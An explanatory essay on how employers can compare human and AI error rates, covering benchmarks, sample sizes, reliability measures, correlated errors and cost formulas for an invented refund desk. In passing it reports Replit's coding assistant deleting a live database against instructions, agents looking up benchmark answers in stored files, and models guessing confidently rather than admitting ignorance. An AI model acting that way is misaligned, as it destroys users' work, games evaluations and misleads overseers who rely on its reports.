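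NHTSA's 94% figure also counts only the occasions when driving went wrong. Zipper quotes Liu's rough estimate that 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or hand over control are routine for people. Neither figure shows whether people or machines should do all the driving, because both describe what failures are like without giving the number of failures per mile.

The same caution applies outside driving. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure causes 50% to 90% of accidents in safety-critical industries, but they warn that the label "human error" can hide deeper faults in a system. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators made mistakes while reading unclear signals on a control panel. Automating their work without fixing the signals would have given the machine the same bad information.

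### How often people get it wrong

Most office work has no equivalent of police records and mileage, but researchers have measured error rates for some of its component tasks. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Maryam Garza and colleagues pooled the results of 93 papers on how medical researchers get data into computers. When one person typed in data from a form, 0.29% of the fields were wrong. When two people typed in the same form and someone resolved the differences, the rate was 0.14%. The error rate was much higher, 6.57%, when people had to pick the right facts out of a patient's medical record.

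People make errors more often in spreadsheets than in typing. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998), Raymond Panko concluded from experiments and audits that people make errors in a few per cent of all cells. At 2% per formula, a sheet with 100 independent formulas has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. For large spreadsheets, asking how many errors there are is therefore more useful than asking whether there are any.

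Hardeep Singh, Ashley Meyer and Eric Thomas estimated in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014) that about 5% of American adults who see a doctor outside hospital experience a diagnostic error each year. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), David Newman-Toker and colleagues looked only at dangerous diseases and put the average error rate at about 11%. The rate ranged from 1.5% for heart attacks, which doctors look for constantly, to 62% for spinal abscesses, which are rare and easily mistaken for ordinary back pain. An AI system with a 5% error rate on both would be worse than doctors at spotting heart attacks but far better at spotting spinal abscesses.

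These rates cannot be compared with one another because they are measured per field, per cell and per patient. A typist who gets 0.29% of fields wrong will make at least one mistake on about 6% of twenty-field forms. If a supplier quotes its tool's errors per field and the employer knows only how many forms its staff get wrong, the tool can look about twenty times more accurate than the staff even when both get the same share of fields wrong.

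Safety engineers give each step of a job its own human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Xiao and colleagues name two established ways of estimating it, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) and the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM).

With THERP, an analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook of the method for nuclear power stations gives a probability of 0.001 that a worker will skip an item in a short written procedure with boxes to tick. Without the boxes the probability is 0.003, and in a long procedure without them it is 0.01. At 0.003 per step, a worker has about a 14% chance of making at least one error in fifty steps, if errors are independent and nobody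 catches them.

Erik Hollnagel's CREAM puts more weight on the circumstances. It distinguishes four degrees of control that people can have over their work. The probability of a failure is between 0.000005 and 0.01 when they have time to plan ahead, and between 0.1 and 1 when they are panicking and choosing almost at random.

Xiao and colleagues say that good data are scarce in this field and that analysts still rely on expert judgment, so a probability from a handbook is a poor substitute for measuring an employer's own staff. The methods are more useful as a reminder that a person's error rate changes with working conditions. A refund clerk with a checklist on a quiet morning provides a different baseline from the same clerk without one on the Monday after Christmas, and an employer can sometimes reduce the second clerk's errors by providing a checklist rather than a machine.

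### Two tests of office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, also compares AI and people on whole pieces of office work. The researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. For a published subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled work by people and AI. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

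When GDPval came out in 2025, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026.

A blind comparison takes human error into account, because a professional who does poor work loses. But a loss does not always mean an error, since the graders also cared about style and layout, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore took cases where a professional had beaten GPT-5, a 2025 model, and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would have done serious harm in real use, for instance by giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting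 a customer. Roughly 26% were "bad", and in 23% the expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work. The most common verdict was that the model's work was usable but not as good as the professional's.

GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so catastrophic work made up a little under 2% of everything it produced. We can't tell whether that is high compared with the professionals' work, because the researchers rated severity only for the model's losses. GDPval has a human baseline for quality but none for the most severe errors, which employers have most reason to worry about.

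The tasks also favour a worker who never asks questions, because each request included all the background needed and nobody had to talk to a colleague or a client. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length and left out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI on less tidy work, using 240 freelance projects that clients had commissioned in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and the work a professional delivered. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its previous model and GPT-6 Astra.

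The human failure rate is zero by construction, because the professional's work is the standard, so 41.3% doesn't show that AI fails nearly 60% of the time while people never fail. If the professional made a mistake, it doesn't count against people and makes the standard easier to reach. The index also includes only projects that a freelancer finished, which leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline, misunderstood the brief or disappeared. To measure the human error rate, the researchers would have to give each brief to a second freelancer and have evaluators judge that work the same way. The second freelancer would certainly score below 100%, but nobody knows how far below.

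The index is still very good evidence of how fast AI has improved, since the standard stayed the same while the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. An employer can also use it to estimate how often an AI agent's work would need replacing. But it can't support the second premise of either argument, that machines make fewer mistakes than people or the reverse.

Neither test uses the people a particular employer would hire. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial that is closer to the choice an employer faces. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. The result shows that a model can score highly on self-contained tasks and still be far from an acceptable colleague. But the standard describes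 what employees should achieve, and even good staff sometimes miss it. A fairer trial would include work by current employees and grade everything blind.

### How many cases are enough

An employer who runs such a trial has to decide how many cases to include. The better the AI system, the more cases it takes to show how good it is, because errors become too rare to count. If a system gets a share p of cases wrong, and cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n cases without an error is:

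(1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean cases in a row is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So an employer who checks 3,000 cases and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean cases needed to show that the error rate is below a given level is three divided by that level. If the employer finds one error, the number of cases needed rises by more than half.

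| To show an error rate below | Cases with no errors | Cases with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

By the same calculation, a supplier's tool that handles twenty refunds perfectly in a demonstration could still have an error rate of nearly 14%. Heinemeier Hansson guesses that a customer-service robot might need an error rate of 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low would require checking some 30,000 answers. To show that a tool makes fewer errors than the staff, an employer needs a sample of work from both. If staff get 4% of refunds wrong and the tool 2%, the employer needs about 1,100 cases from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

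Road deaths pose the same problem on a larger scale. Americans suffered 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it did better. Waymo had already been in two fatal crashes by the time it reached 127 million miles, although it was not directly responsible for either. Average driving would produce about 1.5 deaths over that distance, so two is no evidence either way. One researcher whom Zipper interviewed divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the average driver's, but agreed that Waymo had driven too few miles for a clear conclusion. Serious injuries are common enough for a clear conclusion, because the gap between 3 crashes and 58 is far too large to be due to chance.

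The cases in a trial also have to resemble the ones that come later. If one refund request in a hundred is unusual, like the one about the parcel that came too late for a funeral, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 such requests. Handling all 30 correctly shows only that the error rate on unusual requests is below about 10%. An employer who cares about those requests has to collect more of them on purpose and report their error rate separately.

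In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) turn this reasoning into a procedure for deciding which AI answers a company can release without review. One AI system writes an answer and another scores it. Human experts check a sample of the answers that pass, and the company adopts a release rule only if they find fewer errors than would be likely if the error rate were at the company's limit. Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5%. As the experts checked more answers, the share that the company could safely release rose from 2.5% to 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores from the second AI system either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. Even when the experts had checked the most answers, people would still have handled about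 three-quarters of the questions.

Their guarantee holds only while both AI systems remain unchanged after the checks. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Zipper that self-driving car companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it says it tests each major update before release. A retailer that handles 100 refunds a day needs a month to collect 3,000 cases. If its supplier changes the model every few weeks, the retailer will only ever have evidence about a version it no longer uses.

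## Why equal error rates can mean unequal reliability

An error rate only counts mistakes. Reliability also covers how consistent the work is, how well it holds up when conditions change, how predictable the failures are and how much harm they do. Suppose a retailer has checked enough cases to know that its staff and its AI tool each get 2% of refunds wrong. They could still be very different to manage. The staff might make mistakes mainly on refunds involving gift cards, ask a supervisor about most of those refunds, and lose the company a few dollars when they don't ask. The tool might make mistakes on any kind of refund, give no warning, and occasionally pay a customer a hundred times too much.

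Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields have long judged reliability on these four dimensions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI agents and shows how to measure each one.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency means getting the same result on the same case every time. Take two clerks, Ana and Ben, who each get 10% of refunds wrong. Ana is always wrong on gift cards, which make up a tenth of the work, and always right on everything else. Ben has a 90% chance of being right on any refund, so two customers with identical claims may get different answers. Ana's manager can explain the gift-card rule once or give those cases to someone else, but Ben's manager has no particular mistake to correct. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as:

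consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Over five attempts at each refund, Ana would average 1 and Ben about 0.71.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. A payroll tool may work until someone swaps two columns in the timesheet, or a support tool may handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

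Predictability is how well anyone can tell beforehand which cases will go wrong, usually from the worker's confidence. It depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a worker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Discrimination is how much more confident they are when they are right than when they are wrong. An assistant who says "70% sure" about every invoice and is right about 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the accountant still doesn't know which invoices to check.

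The last dimension is severity, which Rabanser and colleagues measure under "safety". Two filing clerks can make the same number of mistakes, but one puts documents in the wrong folder while the other sometimes deletes the shared drive. The researchers cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, such as the small share of GPT-5's work that GDPval graders called catastrophic.

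### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The Princeton University team published a first version of the study in February 2026, covering 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24.

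Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools time out or return errors, and changed details such as date formats. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was. They also used a language model to check the τ-bench records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

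Accuracy rose substantially from older to newer models, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

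The newest models also broke rules much less often, and most of the remaining violations were minor or moderate. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a particular problem for a refund desk.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores online. The agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, mostly because it fails so regularly. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover models released in the autumn of 2026.

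The tracker also lists two corrections. The original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers in a stored file or on websites that host them, until the researchers blocked access to both.

The slow rise in reliability is partly a result of how the score works. Most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness to broken tools and changed formats, so a third of the overall score has little room to improve. The finding of a slow rise is more convincing for consistency and discrimination, which have plenty of room to improve, but it still rests on two sets of tasks and one agent setup for each.

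The study also has no human baseline. Rabanser and colleagues compare agents with the ideal of a reliable coworker, but they didn't test any people by giving them the same task five times. People might do badly on some of these measures. Goldberg's psychologists, for example, were less consistent than formulas fitted to their own judgments. A retailer that wants to know whether its clerks are more consistent than a tool would have to slip some old refund requests back into their work a few weeks later and compare the answers.

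One objection is that improving accuracy will eventually solve the reliability problem, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the study. But they think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the nature of its failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their forecast is a guess rather than a result of the study.

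### Knowing when to ask

A worker who doesn't know the answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

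These differences could matter more to an employer than a few points of accuracy. Imagine two tools that each handle 900 of 1,000 refund requests correctly. The cautious tool guesses on 4% of the remaining 100 and passes the other 96 to staff. The bold tool guesses on 59% and passes on 41. If staff get 4% of the cases they receive wrong, the results are:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Cautious tool | Bold tool |
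|---|---|---|
| Handled correctly by the tool | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong guesses | 4 | 59 |
| Passed to staff | 96 | 41 |
| Staff errors on those | about 4 | about 2 |
| Errors that reach customers | about 8 | about 61 |

Even if staff also find these cases hard and get 20% of them wrong, the cautious tool lets through about 23 errors and the bold one about 67. But staff handle more than twice as many cases with the cautious tool. A low guessing rate is not enough by itself, because a tool that passed every request to staff would never guess but would also do no work. A worker's questions are valuable only if most of them are about cases that would otherwise have gone wrong.

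High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues pair a task that an agent completed with one it failed, and count how often the agent was more confident about the completed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker, at 80%, scores 0.54. A manager who used its stated confidence to decide which work to check would do little better than picking at random.

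In a direct comparison, people's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than AI models' confidence was. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 members of the public and four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, photographs of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence. They asked which ones were AI-generated, a problem that refund desks now face. People were right about 30% of the time at the second-lowest of seven confidence levels and 82% of the time at the highest. All four models tended to be less accurate when they reported more confidence. People answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, while the models did so in only 9 of 5,600 answers. Newer models may do better, but an employer shouldn't assume that a tool's stated confidence indicates accuracy in the way a colleague's would.

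### Errors that arrive together

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together, because the same cause affects many cases or many decision-makers. Suppose a retailer has 10,000 refund requests and a 2% error rate. If each error is a separate accident, such as a misread date, the retailer should expect 200 errors, with a standard deviation of:

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average, so the total will nearly always fall between 160 and 240.

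Now suppose that a single AI model handles all 10,000 requests, with a 2% chance that it misreads the refund rule and gets every request wrong, and a 98% chance that it makes no errors. The average is still 200 errors, but the standard deviation is 1,400.

Real cases fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between errors on any two requests, the standard deviation is:

14 × √(1 + 9,999 × r)

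With r at only 0.01, this comes to about 141, ten times the figure for independent errors, so even a small shared cause makes the total much harder to predict.

Correlated errors are worse for a company that can deal with 200 angry customers but not 10,000. They are also easier to find. If the model has misread the rule, checking any one request will reveal it, and correcting the instructions fixes all the later ones. With independent errors at 2%, a supervisor who checks ten requests has an 18% chance of finding a mistake. Correlated errors are most dangerous when nobody checks for a while, or when a new policy or model version could cause another misreading after the initial trial.

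Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two workers each get 2% of cases wrong independently, they will both be wrong on 0.04% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they will both be wrong on 2%, and the second worker will catch none of the first's errors. An employer might hope to avoid shared mistakes by having one company's model check another's.

### Different models, similar mistakes

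Models from different companies share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

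Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models that got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was sometimes outvoted. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

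Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. At an average correlation of 0.44, six leading judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of models that anyone can download, though the contrast was smaller on a second test. A weaker but different model may therefore sometimes be the more useful checker.

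Some of this similarity may come from the tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces most of one pattern of shared errors to a preference for particular answer letters, which would not affect a decision about a refund. But models also fail together on questions without lettered answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or about 5%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that small models asked to estimate quantities tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions, so averaging their answers can't remove the shared error.

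Part of this overlap in errors comes from hard questions, which any two workers are more likely to get wrong. The cause matters little to an employer, because the second model misses the error either way.

Shared errors can also affect people who deal with many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank job applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. However, every firm was filling the same job, so all the models were presumably right to reject some of those applicants.

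Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as a variety of algorithms would, because the runner-up at one firm can be the top remaining candidate at the next. They add that bias may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in many. The first argument works for jobs but not for refunds, which aren't limited in number. If every shop's tool flags a customer's honest claims as suspicious, that customer can be refused every time.

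Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that relying on one algorithm throws away information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when every firm adopts the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one firm used before. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single system could combine many algorithms and keep the benefit of variety. Research on shared errors suggests that combining today's language models would recover only part of that benefit.

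### People share errors too

Human errors can also be correlated. Staff who learned the returns policy from the same incorrect manual will all apply it wrongly, and so will staff who follow a mistaken office custom that nobody has checked. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that doctors miss most spinal abscesses, so a second doctor may well repeat the first one's mistake.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) offers the most direct comparison. Two dermatologists and two AI models judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than expected by chance, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. The models' shared failures were concentrated on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly with skin tone. This is a counterexample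 to the idea that human errors are always more independent than AI errors, but two people and two models are too few to show which is usual.

Spiro (2026) reports contrary evidence in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Three older models forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from scoring the models against the same outcomes, and the human range would be comparable only if it came from the same questions.

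Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release resembled those of the models across five topics, and suggests that models learned these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to establish this. If it is true, a model could repeat a common human mistake in every case it handles, while only some staff would make it.

### How human and machine errors differ

People and machines can be about equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. In the study of photographic evidence, people were right 64.8% of the time and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, 63.8%. But people rejected 36% of the real photographs and accepted 35% of the fakes, while Gemini 3 Flash rejected no real photographs and accepted 42% of the fakes. For a retailer, people's errors would include rejecting photographs from many honest customers, while the model's errors would all be payments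 to dishonest ones.

The near-tie also depends on the mix of photographs. Half of those that people judged were fake, compared with six in seven of those that the models judged. If only one claim in twenty came with a fake, Gemini 3 Flash would be right about 98% of the time and people about 64%, but a tool that accepted every photograph would be right 95% of the time. Fraudsters can also choose the image generator whose fakes are hardest to detect. Gemini 3 Flash caught only 14% of the fakes from that generator. People caught 48.5%, though they might have done as well by guessing.

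*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) found a similar difference. Two face-recognition programs judged whether 5,460 pairs of photographs showed the same person. At least one program was wrong on 363 pairs, failing to recognise the same person in 237 and matching two different people in 126. The researchers had three people judge each of these pairs, along with 180 that both programs had judged correctly, and counted their average answer as the human one.

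People were wrong on only 6 of the 126 false matches, and on none of the 90 pairs of different people that the programs had got right. They did much worse with two photographs of the same person, rejecting about 30% of those pairs. Most of these errors were on pairs that the programs had also got wrong, especially pairs that both programs had got wrong. So people would be a good check on false matches, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person, but a poor check on missed matches. Since the researchers chose most of the pairs because a program had failed on them, the figures don't show whether people or programs make fewer errors overall.

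People's error rates also depended on the race of the faces they saw. White participants were wrong on 10% of pairs of white faces and 45% of pairs of black faces, while black participants were wrong on 4% of pairs of black faces and 55% of pairs of white faces. Asian participants didn't do best on Asian faces, so the evidence that people do better on faces of their own race is only partial. Still, it suggests that three reviewers from the same background may be a weaker safeguard than you'd expect from three people.

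People and programs failed on partly different pairs, so the number of errors people corrected depended heavily on which pairs they reviewed. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues had people start with the pairs on which the two programs disagreed or were least certain. Reviewing 10% of all pairs in this order corrected 148 errors, compared with 27 when people reviewed the same number without this ordering.

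## What errors cost an employer choosing between an AI tool and staff

The third premise of the case for automating is that the machine's mistakes cost no more than people's mistakes. An employer can do without that premise, because a tool that makes more mistakes, and worse ones, may still be the cheaper choice if it does the work for much less. The employer has to compare the whole cost of a case:

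cost per case = doing the work + checking it + error rate × (share caught × repair cost + share missed × loss)

The share caught is the catch rate. The repair cost is what it costs to fix an error before it does harm, such as a clerk's pay for the few minutes it takes to correct an amount. The loss is severity measured in money, counting only what the employer loses.

### The refund desk in dollars

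The figures in this example are invented. Repairing an error costs the retailer $5, and each missed error costs it L dollars on average. Staff handle a refund for $4.00, get 2% wrong and catch half of those errors themselves. The AI tool handles a refund for $0.20 and gets 3% wrong, and the retailer's ordinary bookkeeping catches a fifth of those errors. The retailer can also pay a person $1.50 per refund to check the tool's decision before any money goes out. A good check catches 70% of the tool's errors and a weak one 30%.

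For staff, the formula gives 4.00 + 0.02 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × L), or 4.05 + 0.010L. The other rows use the same formula.

| Arrangement | Cost per refund | L = $20 | L = $100 | L = $250 | L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4.05 + 0.010L | $4.25 | $5.05 | $6.55 | $14.05 |
| AI, unchecked | 0.23 + 0.024L | $0.71 | $2.63 | $6.23 | $24.23 |
| AI, good check | 1.805 + 0.009L | $1.99 | $2.71 | $4.06 | $10.81 |
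| AI, weak check | 1.745 + 0.021L | $2.17 | $3.85 | $7.00 | $22.75 |

The unchecked tool costs less than staff as long as each missed error costs less than about $273, even though it makes 50% more errors and lets through more than twice as many. Over a hundred refunds, it saves $382 but lets through 1.4 more errors, a saving of about $273 per extra missed error. If each missed error costs less than $105, the unchecked tool is the cheapest arrangement.

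With a good check, the tool is cheaper than staff whatever a missed error costs, because it costs less to begin with and lets through slightly fewer errors. With a weak check, staff are cheaper than the checked tool once a missed error costs more than about $210. The weak check is never worth buying in this example, because the retailer would save money by dropping it below $210 and by keeping its staff above $210.

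The check has to catch at least two-thirds of the tool's errors for the tool to be the cheaper choice however much each error costs, and the good check only just meets that threshold. A retailer that has carefully measured its tool's error rate but guessed what share of errors its checkers catch still doesn't know which arrangement is cheapest.

The loss also differs from one refund to the next. The retailer loses $30 if it pays a $30 refund that it didn't owe, but if it wrongly refuses one, it may lose a customer who would have spent hundreds of dollars. It could therefore pay for checks on the tool's decisions only when the item is expensive.

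The table assumes that a missed error costs the same whoever makes it. If the tool occasionally pays a customer a hundred times too much, its average loss will be higher. If its missed errors cost twice as much as the staff's, the unchecked tool is cheaper than staff only while a staff error costs less than about $100. An average is also a poor guide to a month in which correlated errors arrive at once, which a small firm might not survive.

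The cheapest arrangement for the retailer may not do the least harm. Customers' losses enter the formula only if the customers leave, complain or have a legal claim. At a loss of $50 per missed error, the retailer's cheapest choice is the unchecked tool, which lets through more errors than any other arrangement in the table.

### When a check is worth paying for

Checking every refund is wasteful if the retailer can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. A person should review an item if:

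chance that it is wrong > chance that it is still wrong after review + cost of review ÷ loss per error

Suppose reviewing a refund costs $1.50 and 0.9% of reviewed refunds are still wrong. If an error costs $50, the retailer should review only refunds with more than a 3.9% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $1,000, it should review every refund with more than about a 1% chance. A supplier that recommends one confidence threshold for all purposes will be wrong for most of them. The rule also works only if the tool's confidence helps predict its errors, and many tools' confidence does not.

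In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much review that information could save. He tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial firms, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling accounts. To keep errors below 1%, people had to review all the output of a plain tool, because it gave them no way to choose what to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline questions that the document couldn't answer, people could start with the least confident answers and review only 49% of the output. Having the tool also check its own work cut this to 44% but took more than twice as long as the plain tool. Errors stayed below 1% in 17 of 20 cases without this extra check and in 16 with it.

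Skipping half the checks would save the retailer about 75 cents per refund, but the 49% is too uncertain to use in a budget. Ahuja worked alone with a small sample, mostly of artificial documents that were cleaner than real ones, and the tools' confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study offers more convincing evidence that a successful demonstration proves little. Of 72 combinations of task, model and setup, 57 produced a perfect result at least once, but only 32 met Ahuja's standards for regular use, which included 99% accuracy and the same answer each time.

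The cost of each check matters as much as the number of checks. Ahuja argues that a tool can pay for itself even if people review everything, as long as reviewing an answer costs much less than producing it. At the refund desk, a reviewer can check a decision about an unopened item by looking at a date. But for the parcel that came too late for a funeral, the reviewer has to phone the customer and hear the whole story, which is most of the work of making the decision. In the invented example, the tool with a good check loses its advantage once the check costs about $3.75, unless errors are very expensive.

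Using a second AI system as the checker is cheaper, but the same calculation applies. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up lines in company accounts. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Almost every review checked either every line or none, and the change from none to all came close to that rate. In another test, on 20 sets of documents, using a cheaper model's drafts plus a review cost 2.2 times as much as using a stronger model alone, and no errors were missed either way.

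A human checker may also stop checking when the effort outweighs the benefit to them, and that point is different for the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and accept the result unchecked. Its cost function closely resembles the one above, but the worker chooses how thoroughly to check and bears only part of the loss.

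Suppose a missed refund error costs the retailer $500. A good check prevents 1.5 missed errors per hundred refunds, which saves the retailer $7.50 per refund and takes $1.50 of effort. If the checker bears a tenth of the loss, through complaints or a smaller bonus, the check saves them only 75 cents. A checker who weighed only their own savings against the effort would approve every refund unread, even if they were not lazy and did not trust the machine too much.

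Huang and colleagues also prove that a better AI system can leave the employer worse off. If the retailer's supplier halves the tool's error rate to 1.5%, the checker may decide that checking is no longer worth the effort. The retailer would then miss 1.2% of refunds, compared with 0.9% when it had the worse tool and a diligent checker. The proof shows that incentives alone can cause this, but not how often real checkers stop checking.

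### Other ways to divide the work

The retailer could also keep its staff and have AI check their work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. In the simulation, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and officials review the flagged cases. If officials correct 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors. If they correct all of them, 21 do. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises those numbers to 24 and 27, because people find some kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

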